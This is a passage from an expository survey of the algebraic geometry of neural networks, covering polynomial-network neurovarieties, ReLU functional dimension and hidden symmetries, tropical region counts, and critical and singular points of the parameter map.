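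Deeper networks can have several dips. Dao and Rodriguez found examples with two to five, all with r = 2. The largest example has two inputs, one output and 14 hidden layers, and in its deepest dip the width falls from 143 neurons to 13 and then rises to 50. The network's Jacobian has 16,385 rows and 17,699 columns, and its full rank proves that the network fills the space. The only evidence that the widths in these examples are minimal comes from ranks at sampled weights, since there are no matching upper bounds.

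This is large for an exact calculation but small for a neural network. With 784 inputs, the pixels of a 28 by 28 image, a network with two hidden layers of squaring activations and one output computes a polynomial with about 15.9 billion coefficients, so it needs at least that many weights to fill its ambient space.

### Equations that put a function out of reach

The dimension doesn't tell us whether the network can compute a particular function. As with attention layers, we can rule a function out if its coefficients violate an equation that holds on the whole neurovariety. The network then can't approximate the function arbitrarily closely either.

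Akbari and Jamshidi (2026), in *Algebraic Expressivity Certificates for Shallow Polynomial Neural Networks*, compute such equations automatically for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their program writes each output coefficient as a polynomial in the weights and then uses a Gröbner basis to eliminate the weights. What remains is a list of equations in the coefficients alone that generates all the others. For (2,2,1) with r = 4, write the output as Ax_1^4 + Bx_1^3 x_2 + Cx_1^2 x_2^2 + Dx_1 x_2^3 + Ex_2^4. The program returns a single equation:

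72ACE − 27AD^2 − 27B^2 E + 9BCD − 2C^3 = 0.

For x_1^2 x_2^2 the left side is −2, so the network can't compute this function. For x_1^3 x_2 the left side is 0, but the network can't compute it either. Two hidden neurons can approximate it arbitrarily closely, but computing it exactly takes four. For r = 2 the equations determine which functions the network can compute over the complex numbers, and also for real networks with one output, because there the function space equals the neurovariety.

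A function that violates an equation may still be close to one that the network can compute. For example, the network (3,2,1) with r = 2 cannot compute x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2, because the matrix of this quadratic has rank 3. Akbari and Jamshidi calculated that the smallest possible mean squared error is exactly 1/6 for inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, where the target always equals 1. They assumed that all output weights are positive, but allowing negative ones does not lower the error. In a single training run on 10,000 points, the error levelled off at about 0.16.

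Computing the equations by elimination is slow. Akbari and Jamshidi tried all 100 combinations of 2 to 6 inputs, 2 to 6 hidden neurons and r from 2 to 5, with a limit of one hour each. Only 33 finished, 20 of them with r = 2 and just two with r = 5. Of these 33, 21 had no equations, and they were exactly the ones where the dimension theorems predict a filling architecture. The slowest finished run was (6,3,1) with r = 2, which took 22 minutes and returned 105 equations. Linear algebra gives the same equations immediately, as the 4 by 4 minors of a symmetric 6 by 6 matrix. The timeouts show the limits of this direct method, and programs that use more of the structure might get further.

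For networks with more outputs or layers, Kubjas and colleagues needed additional theory. To describe (3,3,3) with r = 2, a 15-dimensional set in an 18-dimensional space, they used Grassmannians, the spaces that parametrise planes of a given dimension. For (2,2,2,2) with r = 2, an 8-dimensional set in a 10-dimensional space, they used the Hilbert–Burch theorem from commutative algebra.

Some equations are too large to write down even when the dimension is easy to find. The Jacobian program shows that the neurovariety of (4,6,4,1) with r = 2 has dimension 34 in a 35-dimensional space, so a single equation describes it. Dao and Rodriguez note that this variety had already appeared in work on sums of squares, which found that its degree is 38,475. By comparison, the Boltzmann-machine equation, which was already too long to write out, has degree 110.

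### Counting functions over a finite field

If the weights themselves are remainders modulo a prime, there are only finitely many functions, and we can count them. Zubkov, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity of Shallow Neural Networks Over Finite Fields*, do this for networks with one hidden layer. Their fields have q elements, where q is a prime or a power of a prime p, and they compare the number of polynomials that a network computes with the size of the ambient space. With one hidden neuron, the number is

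(q^(d_0) − 1)(q^(d_2) − 1)/(q − 1) + 1.

For large q this is close to q^(d_0 + d_2 − 1), and the exponent is the dimension of the same network over the real numbers.

Counting can also show a gap that the dimension does not. Over the real numbers, the architecture (2,2,2) with r = 2 is filling, but its networks leave a region of the ambient space uncovered. Zubkov and colleagues found that over finite fields these networks compute only about half of all pairs of quadratics.

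| Prime | Pairs computed | All pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 393 | 729 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 7,945 | 15,625 | 0.508 |
| 7 | 59,185 | 117,649 | 0.503 |
| 13 | 2,415,673 | 4,826,809 | 0.500 |

The paper labels the last row 11, but the label should be 13, since 4,826,809 is 13^6. A typical pair can be reached if a certain quadratic equation has its roots in the field. Over the complex numbers it always does, but over a finite field about half of all quadratics have no roots in that field.

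Zubkov and colleagues state as a conjecture that the share approaches 1/2. It follows from their own formula for networks with two hidden neurons, which for (2,2,2) and an odd prime q simplifies to

1 + (q + 1)(q^3 − 1) + q^2 (q^2 − 1)^2 / 2.

The first two terms count the pairs in which one quadratic is a multiple of the other. The last term counts all other pairs, and it dominates as q grows. Dividing the total by q^6 gives a share that tends to 1/2.

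Modulo p, (a + b)^p = a^p + b^p, so the activation x^p creates no cross terms between inputs. A network with activation degree r = p therefore computes exactly as many polynomials as a linear network of the same widths. More generally, multiplying r by p does not change the number of polynomials a network computes.

Zubkov and colleagues suggest that such counts could help explain networks with quantised weights, stored in a few bits to save memory and energy. The link is loose, because quantised networks usually round their results, while arithmetic modulo p wraps around. Zubkov and colleagues also count x and x^p as different polynomials, although the two take the same value at every element of the field with p elements.

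Their formulas allow any number of inputs and outputs but at most two hidden neurons, except in special cases such as one output with r = 2. With two neurons and r not a power of p, a pair of outputs that are not proportional determines the two powers that produced it. With three neurons, several sets of powers can produce the same outputs, so the formula would count those outputs more than once. Listing every weight setting is possible only for very small networks, since even (2,2,2) has 815,730,721 settings modulo 13.

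## ReLU networks: equations, symmetries and sampled dimension

A hidden neuron with the ReLU activation max(0, z) either outputs zero, and is then called inactive, or passes its input on unchanged, depending on the weights and the network's input. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network behaves like a linear network without the inactive neurons, so its output is a polynomial in the weights and biases. When a neuron switches, the output is given by a different polynomial. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, prove that finitely many such polynomials cover all weights and inputs.

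Polynomial networks have an ambient space with one coordinate for each coefficient, but ReLU networks have no such finite list of coordinates. The functions max(0, x − t), one for each number t, are linearly independent, because a combination of them has a kink at every t whose coefficient is nonzero. A single ReLU neuron can compute each of them, so no finite-dimensional vector space contains its function space. The Jacobian rank can still be defined, but it can differ from one region of weight space to another.

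### One neuron on an interval

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output,

f(x) = a·max(0, bx + c) + e,

and consider only inputs between −1 and 1. Let s(x) be 1 where the neuron is active and 0 elsewhere. The derivatives of f with respect to a, b, c and e are the functions

s(x)(bx + c), a·s(x)x, a·s(x) and 1.

If a is not zero, the first derivative is a combination of the second and third, so the four derivatives span the same space as s(x)x, s(x) and 1. The dimension of this space depends on the point x = −c/b where the neuron switches.

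- If the kink lies inside the interval (|c| < |b|), the three functions are independent and the dimension is 3. The three degrees of freedom are the height of the flat part, the position of the kink and the slope of the other part.
- If the neuron is always active (c > |b|), s is 1 everywhere and only x and 1 remain. The dimension is 2, because f is a straight line.
- If the neuron is never active (c < −|b|), f is the constant e and the dimension is 1.

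If b and c are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred at zero, the first case has probability 1/2 and the other two have probability 1/4 each. In a polynomial network, by contrast, the rank falls below its maximum only on a set of measure zero. The ReLU neuron differs because the determinants that decide its rank are different polynomials in different regions, and some of these polynomials are identically zero.

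The dimension also depends on the set of inputs. If the inputs cover the whole real line, they always include the kink, so the dimension is 3 whenever a and b are non-zero.

### Functional dimension

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues turn this rank into a general definition. For fixed weights and a finite list of inputs at which the output depends smoothly on the weights, they collect the network's outputs in one vector and take its Jacobian with respect to the weights and biases. The rank of this matrix is the batch functional dimension. The functional dimension at these weights is the largest batch functional dimension over all such lists.

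For the neuron with a kink, two inputs on the active side and one on the flat side give rank 3, which is the maximum. Inputs from the active side alone give rank at most 2. For most weight settings in larger networks, d_0 + 1 inputs in each linear region are enough to reach the maximum rank, as long as they do not lie in a common hyperplane. These inputs determine the linear function on that region, so further inputs from it do not raise the rank.

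Rescaling removes one dimension for each hidden neuron, as it does in polynomial networks, although the scaling factor must now be positive and also applies to the bias. The functional dimension is therefore at most

(number of weights and biases) − (number of hidden neurons) = d_1 d_0 + d_2 d_1 + ... + d_L d_(L−1) + d_L.

For the single neuron above, this gives 4 − 1 = 3.

The architecture (1,2,1) has seven parameters, so the bound is 5. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues also apply a ReLU to the output, and one of their examples is

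max(0, max(0, 2x − 5) + max(0, −x + 4) + 1).

The function's graph has kinks at 2.5 and 4 and slopes −1, 1 and 2. Two kinks, three slopes and a height describe it, but the middle slope is the sum of the outer two because both hidden neurons are active there, so the dimension is 5 rather than 6. At other weights of the same architecture, the output ReLU cuts off everything except one rising line. The function is then determined by one kink and one slope, so the dimension is 2.

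Every architecture whose widths strictly decrease reaches the bound at some weights. The proof adds layers one at a time at the front. Each neuron in a new first layer creates a kink along a hyperplane in input space. A hyperplane has d_0 degrees of freedom, so a suitable layer of d_1 neurons adds d_0 d_1 dimensions.

Networks with one neuron in every layer fall short of the bound once they have four layers of weights. The bound grows by one with each layer, but the functional dimension never exceeds 4. After a few layers, the graph has at most two flat parts joined by a sloping one, so at most four numbers describe it, the positions of the kinks and the heights of the flat parts. Another layer can rescale, shift, flip or clip this shape but cannot add a new piece.

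The set of weights with functional dimension at least k is open, so if the rank is k at one weight setting, it is at least k at all sufficiently close settings.

### Hidden symmetries

A hidden symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged and is not a combination of rescalings and permutations of neurons. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four ways such symmetries arise.

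- A neuron is inactive for every input and stays inactive after small changes. Small changes to its weights then have no effect.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time. The weight between them then has no effect.
- A later layer flattens out kinks that an earlier layer made, along with the influence of some earlier weights.
- The outputs of a hidden layer lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace. A neuron in the next layer then reacts only to what happens in that subspace, and its weights can change in the other directions.

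The first mechanism is easy to find in the second hidden layer and beyond. Neurons there receive only non-negative inputs, so one with negative weights and a negative bias never switches on. If the previous layer has n neurons and the weights and biases are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, a given neuron has all negative weights and a negative bias with probability 1/2^(n+1). Networks with at least two hidden layers therefore have a set of parameters of positive measure on which the functional dimension stays below the bound.

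In the other direction, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weights of positive measure has no hidden symmetries. Each neuron switches on or off along a surface in input space, which is flat for the first layer and bent for later ones. Their proof uses a criterion that Rolnick and Kording published in 2020, which states that the function determines the weights up to rescalings and permutations if the surfaces of every two neurons in neighbouring layers cross and some further conditions hold. To make the surfaces cross, the proof gives a neuron positive weights and a negative bias. Such a neuron switches somewhere on every ray from the origin through non-negative values, so other surfaces are likely to cross its surface.

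Phuong and Lampert had proved the same in 2020 for networks whose widths never increase. Neither theorem covers architectures such as (3,4,2,4,1), which widen and then become narrower than the input.

So for most architectures of interest, both kinds of weights occupy a positive share of weight space. The theorems do not give the size of either share.

### Sampling the functional dimension

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated the shares by experiment. Their networks had one output, the same width w for the input and all hidden layers, and four, five or six layers of weights. For each architecture they drew 5,000 parameter settings, with weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/w, the usual initialisation for ReLU networks, and biases from a normal distribution with variance 0.01. They then computed the Jacobian rank on random inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the upper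 bound on the rank. For (5,5,5,5,1), which has no output bias in their setup, the bound is 95 − 15 = 80, so they used about 8,000 inputs.

The table shows the share of networks whose rank reached the bound.

| Layers of weights | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The share falls sharply with depth and rises when the input and the hidden layers widen together. It fell slightly when they fixed the input dimension at 5 and widened only the hidden layers. They suggest that the surfaces of neighbouring layers are more likely to cross in higher dimensions, and that greater depth makes neurons more likely to shut off or flatten what earlier layers built.

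With 5,000 draws, the random error in each percentage is below one point. A larger concern is that the computed rank is only a lower bound on the functional dimension. For example, a single neuron whose kink lies six standard deviations from the centre of the inputs has functional dimension 3 on the whole line. But 8,000 normally distributed inputs will almost certainly all fall on the same side of the kink, so the computed rank will be 1 or 2. The true shares can therefore be higher than those in the table. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick report that their conclusions do not depend on the number of inputs, which suggests that the effect is small.

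Apart from rounding errors, a rank that reaches the bound shows that the functional dimension is maximal at those weights and, because the set of such weights is open, at all nearby ones. It also rules out any continuous family of nearby weights with the same function, beyond those the bound already accounts for. Separate weight settings elsewhere may still compute the same function, so the result is closer to finite than to global identifiability.

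The proofs and the samples agree on the effect of depth. For a fixed width w, the probability that all the neurons from the second hidden layer on escape the all-negative case is

(1 − 1/2^(w+1))^(w(L−2)),

which tends to zero as L grows. So the share of networks with maximal dimension must also tend to zero. The sampled share falls much faster than this formula requires. At width 5, the formula allows up to 85% for four layers and 73% for six, but the samples show 25% and 1%. At width 15 and four layers, the all-negative case affects only about one network in 2,000, and yet a third of the samples fell short. Other mechanisms must cause most of the loss. For the rise with width there is no proof at all, only the samples.

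In architectures where many networks reach the bound, the ranks below it cluster at values about w apart, which hints at the causes. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick argue that neither of their first two mechanisms explains this, because a dead neuron removes 2w dimensions and a pair of neurons that are never active together removes one. But in these networks, a neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight. It has w + 2 parameters and one rescaling, so a dead one removes only w + 1 dimensions. Dead neurons in the last hidden layer could therefore account for some of the clusters.

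All these numbers describe networks before training. The paper leaves the question of how the functional dimension changes during training to future work.

### Equations within activation regions

As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, a ReLU network's outputs are polynomials in its weights, so the methods for polynomial networks also apply. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) fixes a set of inputs and an activation pattern, which lists the neurons active on each input. It then looks for polynomial equations that the outputs satisfy for all weights.

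Suppose first that all m inputs have the same pattern and that the network has no biases. The output table Y, with one row for each output and one column for each input, is then M·X, where X is the table of inputs and M is the product of the weight matrices without the inactive neurons. Let k be the smallest number of active neurons in any hidden layer. As in a linear network of smallest width k, all minors of M of size k + 1 vanish, and so do those of Y. If there are more inputs than input dimensions, the linear relations between the inputs carry over to the outputs. For inputs in general position, Alexandr and Montúfar prove that these two kinds of equations generate all others. When k is at most d_0, d_L and m, the dimension is

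k·min(d_0, m) + k·d_L − k^2,

which is the formula for linear networks with m inputs in place of d_0 if there are fewer of them.

In one of their examples, the architecture is (3,2,2), one hidden neuron is active, and the four inputs are (3,0,−1), (1,1,−1), (3,5,5) and (0,4,0). These inputs satisfy one linear relation, with coefficients 8, −18, −2 and 7. Each of the two outputs must therefore satisfy

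8y_1 − 18y_2 − 2y_3 + 7y_4 = 0,

where y_j is its value on the j-th input. Three quadratic equations also force the last three columns of the output table to be proportional. The eight outputs have only four degrees of freedom.

The equations become more interesting when the inputs lie in several regions, because the regions share weights. Take (2,2,2) without biases, with both hidden neurons active in region 1 and only the first active in region 2. In each region the network is a linear map, given by the matrices M_1 and M_2. The difference M_1 − M_2 contains only the contribution of the second neuron, and M_2 only that of the first, so

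det(M_1 − M_2) = 0 and det M_2 = 0.

The two matrices have eight entries and satisfy two equations, which leaves six dimensions, the same as the eight weights minus two rescalings. If the two regions share a border, the first equation holds for every continuous function that is linear on each of them, because the two linear maps must agree along the border. The second holds because only one neuron is active.

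For any network with one hidden layer and two regions, Alexandr and Montúfar derive four kinds of rank conditions on the regions' matrices, M_1 and M_2. Each matrix has rank at most the number of neurons active in its region. The difference M_1 − M_2 has rank at most the number of neurons active in exactly one region. The two matrices placed side by side, or one above the other, have rank at most the number of neurons active in at least one region. They conjecture that these conditions generate all the equations.

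Deep networks satisfy similar conditions. If the first hidden layer has a single neuron, the output in every region depends on the inputs through the same linear combination. For (2,1,2,2) with one neuron of the second hidden layer active in each of two regions, stacking M_1 on M_2 gives a 4 by 2 matrix of rank one. Setting its six 2 by 2 minors to zero gives all the equations.

### When the expected dimension holds

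We can predict the dimension for one hidden layer by grouping neurons that have the same on–off pattern across the regions. Within these regions, a group of g neurons acts like a linear network and contributes a matrix of rank g, which has g(d_0 + d_2 − g) degrees of freedom. The natural guess for the dimension is the sum of these degrees of freedom over all groups, as long as it does not exceed the number of matrix entries.

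For (4,4,4) with three neurons active in each of two regions and two of them active in both, the groups have sizes 1, 1 and 2. The sum is 7 + 7 + 12 = 26, compared with 32 entries in the two matrices, and Alexandr and Montúfar confirmed this dimension by computer. For (4,3,4) with two neurons active in each region and one shared, the sum is 7 + 7 + 7 = 21, which also agrees with their calculation.

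They prove that the expected dimension holds under a condition on the layer widths. When the hidden layer is no wider than either the input or the output, a short argument shows that the guess above is exact. For generic weights, the neurons' incoming weight vectors are then linearly independent, and so are their outgoing ones. A change in one group could cancel a change in another only if the groups had proportional on–off patterns, and two different non-zero patterns of zeros and ones are never proportional.

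The example (4,4,4) also shows how the dimension depends on the inputs. The network has 32 weights and four rescalings, and its functional dimension over all inputs is 28 for generic weights. On the two regions alone it is 26, because any invertible 2 by 2 matrix can mix the two shared neurons without changing the outputs there. Inputs from a region where only one of these neurons is active rule out this mixing.

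If each region contains at least d_0 linearly independent inputs, the outputs on these inputs determine the matrices, so any equation in the matrix entries becomes an equation in the outputs. Alexandr and Montúfar suggest using such equations to verify networks. An equation can rule out a table of outputs for a single activation pattern. Showing that the network cannot produce the table at all requires ruling it out for every possible pattern, and the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of neurons and inputs. The equations also leave out the inequalities that keep each neuron active or inactive on the chosen inputs.

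### All weights behind one function

Ranks account only for small changes of the weights, whereas a full description of the symmetries must list every weight setting that gives the same function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives such a description for generic weights in bottleneck networks with three layers of weights (two hidden layers). Earlier work had shown that, for networks with one hidden layer, a generic function determines the weights up to rescalings and permutations.

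The second hidden layer differs from the first because it receives only non-negative numbers. A neuron there with positive weights and a positive bias is always active, so it acts linearly. If we raise its bias and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate, the function does not change. The always-active neuron on the interval lost its third dimension in the same way. If several neurons act linearly, we can also mix them with one another without changing the function.

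Linear neurons make a second kind of change possible. Since

max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z),

a neuron can switch to the opposite orientation if something else supplies the missing term z. The linear neurons in the same layer can sometimes do this. Reversing a neuron is a jump to a distant weight setting, so the Jacobian rank cannot detect it.

Other symmetries appear only when layers combine. For any t below 1,

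max(0, max(0, x − t) − (1 − t)) = max(0, x − 1).

The first neuron switches at t, but the second is still inactive there, so the kink never reaches the output and t can vary freely. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that if a network has more than one input and more than one neuron in the first hidden layer, and some neuron of the second hidden layer is active at a point of a first-layer hyperplane, then every generic weight setting that computes the same function has that hyperplane too.

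For the bottleneck networks, they show that these symmetries, rescalings and permutations are the only ones. The set of equivalent weights depends only on the signs of the weights, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two weight settings give the same function.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct deep ReLU networks in which every two consecutive layers are identifiable but the whole network is not, because a later layer can hide what an earlier layer does. For polynomial networks, by contrast, the localization theorem of Usevich and colleagues gives conditions on pairs of layers that guarantee finite identifiability of the whole network.

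### Tropical geometry and the number of regions

Tropical geometry, which also helped to find the dimension of Boltzmann machines, replaces addition by the maximum and multiplication by addition. A tropical polynomial is then a maximum of finitely many affine functions, such as max(0, x, 2x − 1), and is always convex. Every ReLU network computes a difference of two tropical polynomials, which Su and Liu call a tropical rational function in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026). For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so it is not convex.

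Each term of a tropical polynomial has a slope and a constant, which together are the coordinates of a point. The convex hull of these points is a polytope, and the vertices on its upper side correspond to the function's linear regions. Adding two functions adds every point of one polytope to every point of the other, and taking their maximum gives the convex hull of both polytopes. Researchers can therefore track the polytopes through a network layer by layer and count its linear regions by counting vertices.

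With two inputs, three hidden neurons divide the plane along three lines into at most seven regions. For a second hidden layer of three neurons, Su and Liu multiply 7 by 7 and give 49 as the theoretical maximum, but the true maximum is at most 40. At least three of the seven regions have at most one active first-layer neuron. In those regions, the second layer's input depends on at most one varying number, so its three neurons can cut each region into at most four parts. They can cut each of the other four regions into at most seven, which gives at most 4 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 40 regions.

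Su and Liu apply the method to attention layers in the limit where the softmax picks the token with the highest score. For N tokens of length d, H heads and L layers, they find that the maximum number of regions grows like N to the power L·min(H, d − 1).

The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, while the functional dimension is always smaller than the number of parameters, so the linear pieces must depend heavily on one another. This happens even in the (2,3,1) network. Its seven regions each have two slopes and a constant, which makes 21 numbers. But a continuous function whose kinks lie along three lines has only 12 degrees of freedom: six for the lines, three for the change of slope across each line, and three for the linear function on one of the regions. The network has 13 − 3 = 10 degrees of freedom, because the lines, the changes of slope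 and the set of neurons active on that region determine the slopes there, leaving only the constant free.

The slopes and constants of the two tropical polynomials could serve as coordinates, as the coefficients do in a polynomial network. Alexandr and Montúfar cite a theorem that, in these coordinates, equations and inequalities of degree at most L + 1 describe what a network with one output can compute. But the coordinates are not unique, since adding the same convex function to both tropical polynomials leaves their difference unchanged. How the equations and inequalities depend on the architecture is still an open problem.

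## Special weights where the dimension count breaks down

The dimension of a neurovariety is the Jacobian rank at generic weights, but the rank is lower at some exceptional weights. For polynomial networks with a high enough activation degree, these are exactly the weights that make some hidden neuron redundant. Some researchers suggest that training is drawn toward these weights, and that this helps explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

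### Inactive and redundant neurons

The section on deep networks introduced subnetworks, weight settings with an inactive or redundant hidden neuron. A neuron is inactive if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero. Unlike the inactivity of a ReLU neuron, this does not depend on the network's input. With a power activation x^r, a neuron is redundant if its incoming weights are a non-zero multiple λ of those of another neuron in the same layer. It can be removed by adding λ^r times its outgoing weights to those of the other neuron.

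The architecture (2,2,1) with r = 4 shows how this affects the rank. It computes

f = w_1 ℓ_1^4 + w_2 ℓ_2^4, with ℓ_1 = a x_1 + b x_2 and ℓ_2 = c x_1 + e x_2.

There are six weights and two rescalings, so the dimension is 4. The space of quartics in two variables has dimension 5. The derivatives with respect to a and b are 4w_1 ℓ_1^3 x_1 and 4w_1 ℓ_1^3 x_2, and those with respect to c and e have the same form. The derivatives with respect to w_1 and w_2 are ℓ_1^4 and ℓ_2^4. If ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 are not proportional, a linear change of the inputs turns them into x_1 and x_2 without changing the rank. Suppose w_1 is not zero.

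- If w_2 is not zero either, the derivatives span x_1^4, x_1^3 x_2, x_1 x_2^3 and x_2^4, so the rank is 4.
- If w_2 = 0, the derivatives with respect to c and e vanish. Only x_1^4, x_1^3 x_2 and x_2^4 remain, so the rank is 3.
- If c = e = 0, every derivative that involves the second neuron vanishes, and the rank is 2.
- If ℓ_2 is a multiple of ℓ_1, every derivative is ℓ_1^3 times a linear form, and the rank is again 2.

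A critical point of the parameter map is a weight setting where the Jacobian rank is lower than the dimension of the neurovariety. In this network, the critical points are exactly the subnetworks. The same calculation gives this result for every r ≥ 3, but not for r = 2. In that case, the network fills the three-dimensional space of quadratics. At w_2 = 0 the derivatives x_1^2, x_1 x_2 and x_2^2 still span that space, so this weight setting is a subnetwork but not a critical point.

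### Singular points of the neurovariety

A singular point is one where the neurovariety has more independent tangent directions than its dimension, as at a cusp or a self-crossing. Singular points lie in the space of functions, unlike critical points, which lie in the space of weights.

Akbari and Jamshidi's program found the single equation that defines the neurovariety of (2,2,1) with r = 4. The singular points are those where all five partial derivatives of the equation's left side are zero. One example is x_1^4, where the coefficient A of x_1^4 is 1 and the other coefficients, B to E, are zero. The point x_1^4 + x_2^4 is not singular, because the term 72ACE makes the derivative with respect to C equal to 72. The singular points are exactly the multiples of fourth powers of a linear form, which are the functions that one hidden neuron can compute.

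If w_2 = 0, the incoming weights of the second neuron can change without changing the function. The derivative with respect to w_2 is ℓ_2^4, and these fourth powers span all quartics as ℓ_2 varies. At a function like x_1^4, the neurovariety therefore has five linearly independent tangent directions although its dimension is 4, so such functions are singular points.

*Learning on a Razor's Edge* uses curves to show that a singular point of the image need not come from a critical point of the parametrisation, and that a critical point need not produce a singular one. The curve (t^2 − 1, t(t^2 − 1)) crosses itself at the origin, which it reaches at t = 1 and t = −1. The crossing is a singular point, although the derivative of the parametrisation is never zero. The map that sends t to t^3 has derivative zero at t = 0, but its image is the whole line, which has no singular points. Networks behave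 in the same way. For example, with r = 2, the neurovariety of (2,2,1) is the whole space of quadratics, so it has no singular points, but the weight settings with proportional neurons are critical.

### When critical points are exactly the subnetworks

In their 2026 paper on networks with power activations, Kohn and colleagues prove that the critical points are exactly the subnetworks whenever

r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

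where D is the largest width after the input layer, with the output layer included. One direction needs little work, since a subnetwork has a larger fibre than generic weights, and the directions along the fibre reduce the rank. The harder part is to show that no other weights are critical.

As in Massarenti and Mella's proof, a small change in the weights changes an output by a combination of the powers p_i^r and the products p_i^(r−1) h_i, where p_i is the polynomial that neuron i of the last hidden layer receives and h_i is the change in p_i. The rank is maximal if these powers and products are linearly independent whenever h_i is not a multiple of p_i. Newman and Slater's theorem on powers does not apply to the products, because h_i can be almost any polynomial of the right degree.

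Kohn and colleagues instead use Mason's theorem, the polynomial version of the *abc* conjecture in number theory. If three polynomials in one variable add up to zero, have no common factor and are not all constant, then their highest degree is smaller than the number of distinct roots of their product. The product p^(r−1) h has a very high degree but few distinct roots, because the roots of p repeat r − 1 times, so a linear relation among such products would contradict the theorem once r is large. The proof uses an extension of the theorem to any number of polynomials in several variables.

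Mason's theorem only restricts what remains after dividing out common factors, which can be large for neurons in deeper layers. Kohn and colleagues show that enough always remains for the argument to work, but their estimate loses a factor of about D(D − 1) at each layer, so the depth appears as an exponent in the bound.

For (2,2,1), D = 2 and L = 2, so the theorem requires r > 18, but the direct calculation shows that r ≥ 3 is enough. For (2,3,2,3), the theorem requires r > 324, but that architecture has the expected dimension at r = 4. With three layers of weights and a largest width of 100, the bound is about 882 million. The theorem therefore establishes the equivalence only at degrees that nobody uses. Kohn and colleagues do not show that the degree must be this high.

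Other architectures can behave differently. Kohn and colleagues note that single-filter convolutional networks with power activations have no critical points except where they compute the zero function. Dahlgren and colleagues give an example of a residual network in which the activated first-layer outputs cancel before reaching one of the second-layer neurons. The weights are still not critical for any r ≥ 3, because the skip connection carries a signal to that neuron.

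### Subnetworks as equilibria of training

*Learning on a Razor's Edge* shows that in fully connected networks with generic polynomial activations, many subnetworks compute functions that are singular points of the neurovariety. If all outgoing weights of a neuron in the first hidden layer are zero, the function is singular as long as the activation has enough non-zero coefficients. For later layers, the widths must also satisfy a condition. It remains open whether every singular point comes from a subnetwork of this kind, but a computer algebra calculation confirms this for the (2,2,1) network with activation x^3 + x^2. In that case, the neurovariety has dimension 6 in a space of 7 coefficients, and its singular points form a three-dimensional set that consists exactly of the functions computed by subnetworks.

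The paper also examines whether training can stop at such weights. With enough data, the mean squared error is a quadratic function of f − u, where f is the network's function and u is a target polynomial that depends on the data. Weights are a critical point of the loss if the gradient of this error with respect to the weights is zero. This condition depends on u, whereas being a critical point of the parameter map does not. A set of weights is critically exposed if the ambient space contains a ball of targets for each of which the loss has a critical point in the set. For a target drawn at random from a distribution that covers the whole space, the loss then has a critical point in the set with positive probability.

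The theorem covers strict subnetworks, in which some neurons have only zero incoming and outgoing weights. If σ(0) = 0, every derivative with respect to such a neuron's weights is zero. A critical point for the smaller network is therefore also one for the larger network, and strict subnetworks are critically exposed. In the example with x^3 + x^2, the functions of subnetworks form a three-dimensional set, and each is critical for a four-dimensional set of targets. Together these targets fill all seven dimensions.

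Single-filter convolutional networks can also have singular points, but only at self-crossings. For example, a network with a stride-2 filter (a, b, c) followed by a filter (d, e) computes dσ(cx_3) when a = b = e = 0. The filters (c, 0, 0) and (0, d) give the same function, because the second position of the first filter also covers x_3, and two sheets of the neurovariety cross there. The Jacobian has full rank on both sheets, so each weight setting is critical only for a set of targets of the usual size. The functions of subnetworks form a smaller set than all functions, so the targets for which they are critical have measure zero. Away from the zero function, no set of weights defined by additional polynomial equations is critically exposed in these networks.

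The paper reports no training runs. To support the contrast, it cites an earlier finding that convolutional networks still learn well when almost all their weights start at zero. It also leaves open whether the critical points it finds are local minima, where training can end, or saddles, where the gradient is also zero but the loss falls in some directions.

In (2,2,1) with r = 4, both kinds occur for the same function. Let the target be x_1^4 − x_1^2 x_2^2, and let the loss be the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, which is simpler than the mean squared error but is also a quadratic function of f − u. If both neurons receive x_1 and w_1 = w_2 = 1/2, the network computes x_1^4 and the loss is 1. The coefficient of x_1^2 x_2^2 is always

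6(w_1 a^2 b^2 + w_2 c^2 e^2),

which can't be negative while both output weights are positive. The target value is −1, so no nearby weights have a loss below 1. This redundant setting is a local minimum.

Now let w_1 = 1 and set all weights of the second neuron to zero. The function is still x_1^4 and the gradient is zero. But using the second neuron to add −ε(x_1 + x_2)^4 and raising w_1 to 1 + ε changes the loss to 1 − 12ε + 69ε^2. This loss decreases as ε increases from 0 and reaches its minimum of about 0.48 at ε = 2/23, so the strict subnetwork is a saddle.

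The same is true of every strict subnetwork with one hidden layer and one output, unless it already fits the target perfectly. The r-th powers of linear forms span the ambient space, so adding a small multiple of one of them always reduces the error. So for these networks, critical exposure alone is no reason to expect training to end at a strict subnetwork.

### Singular points with every neuron in use

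Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows that some singular points do not come from subnetworks. An exceptional singularity is a singular function that the network computes but that lies outside the closure of the set of functions computed by smaller networks, or by weight matrices of less than maximal rank. We therefore can't assume that a pull towards singular points is a pull towards smaller networks.

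The smallest example uses the architecture (2,2,2,2) with r = 2, whose neurovariety has dimension 8, and the pair of outputs from the section on deep networks,

(x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 and (x_1^2 − x_2^2)^2.

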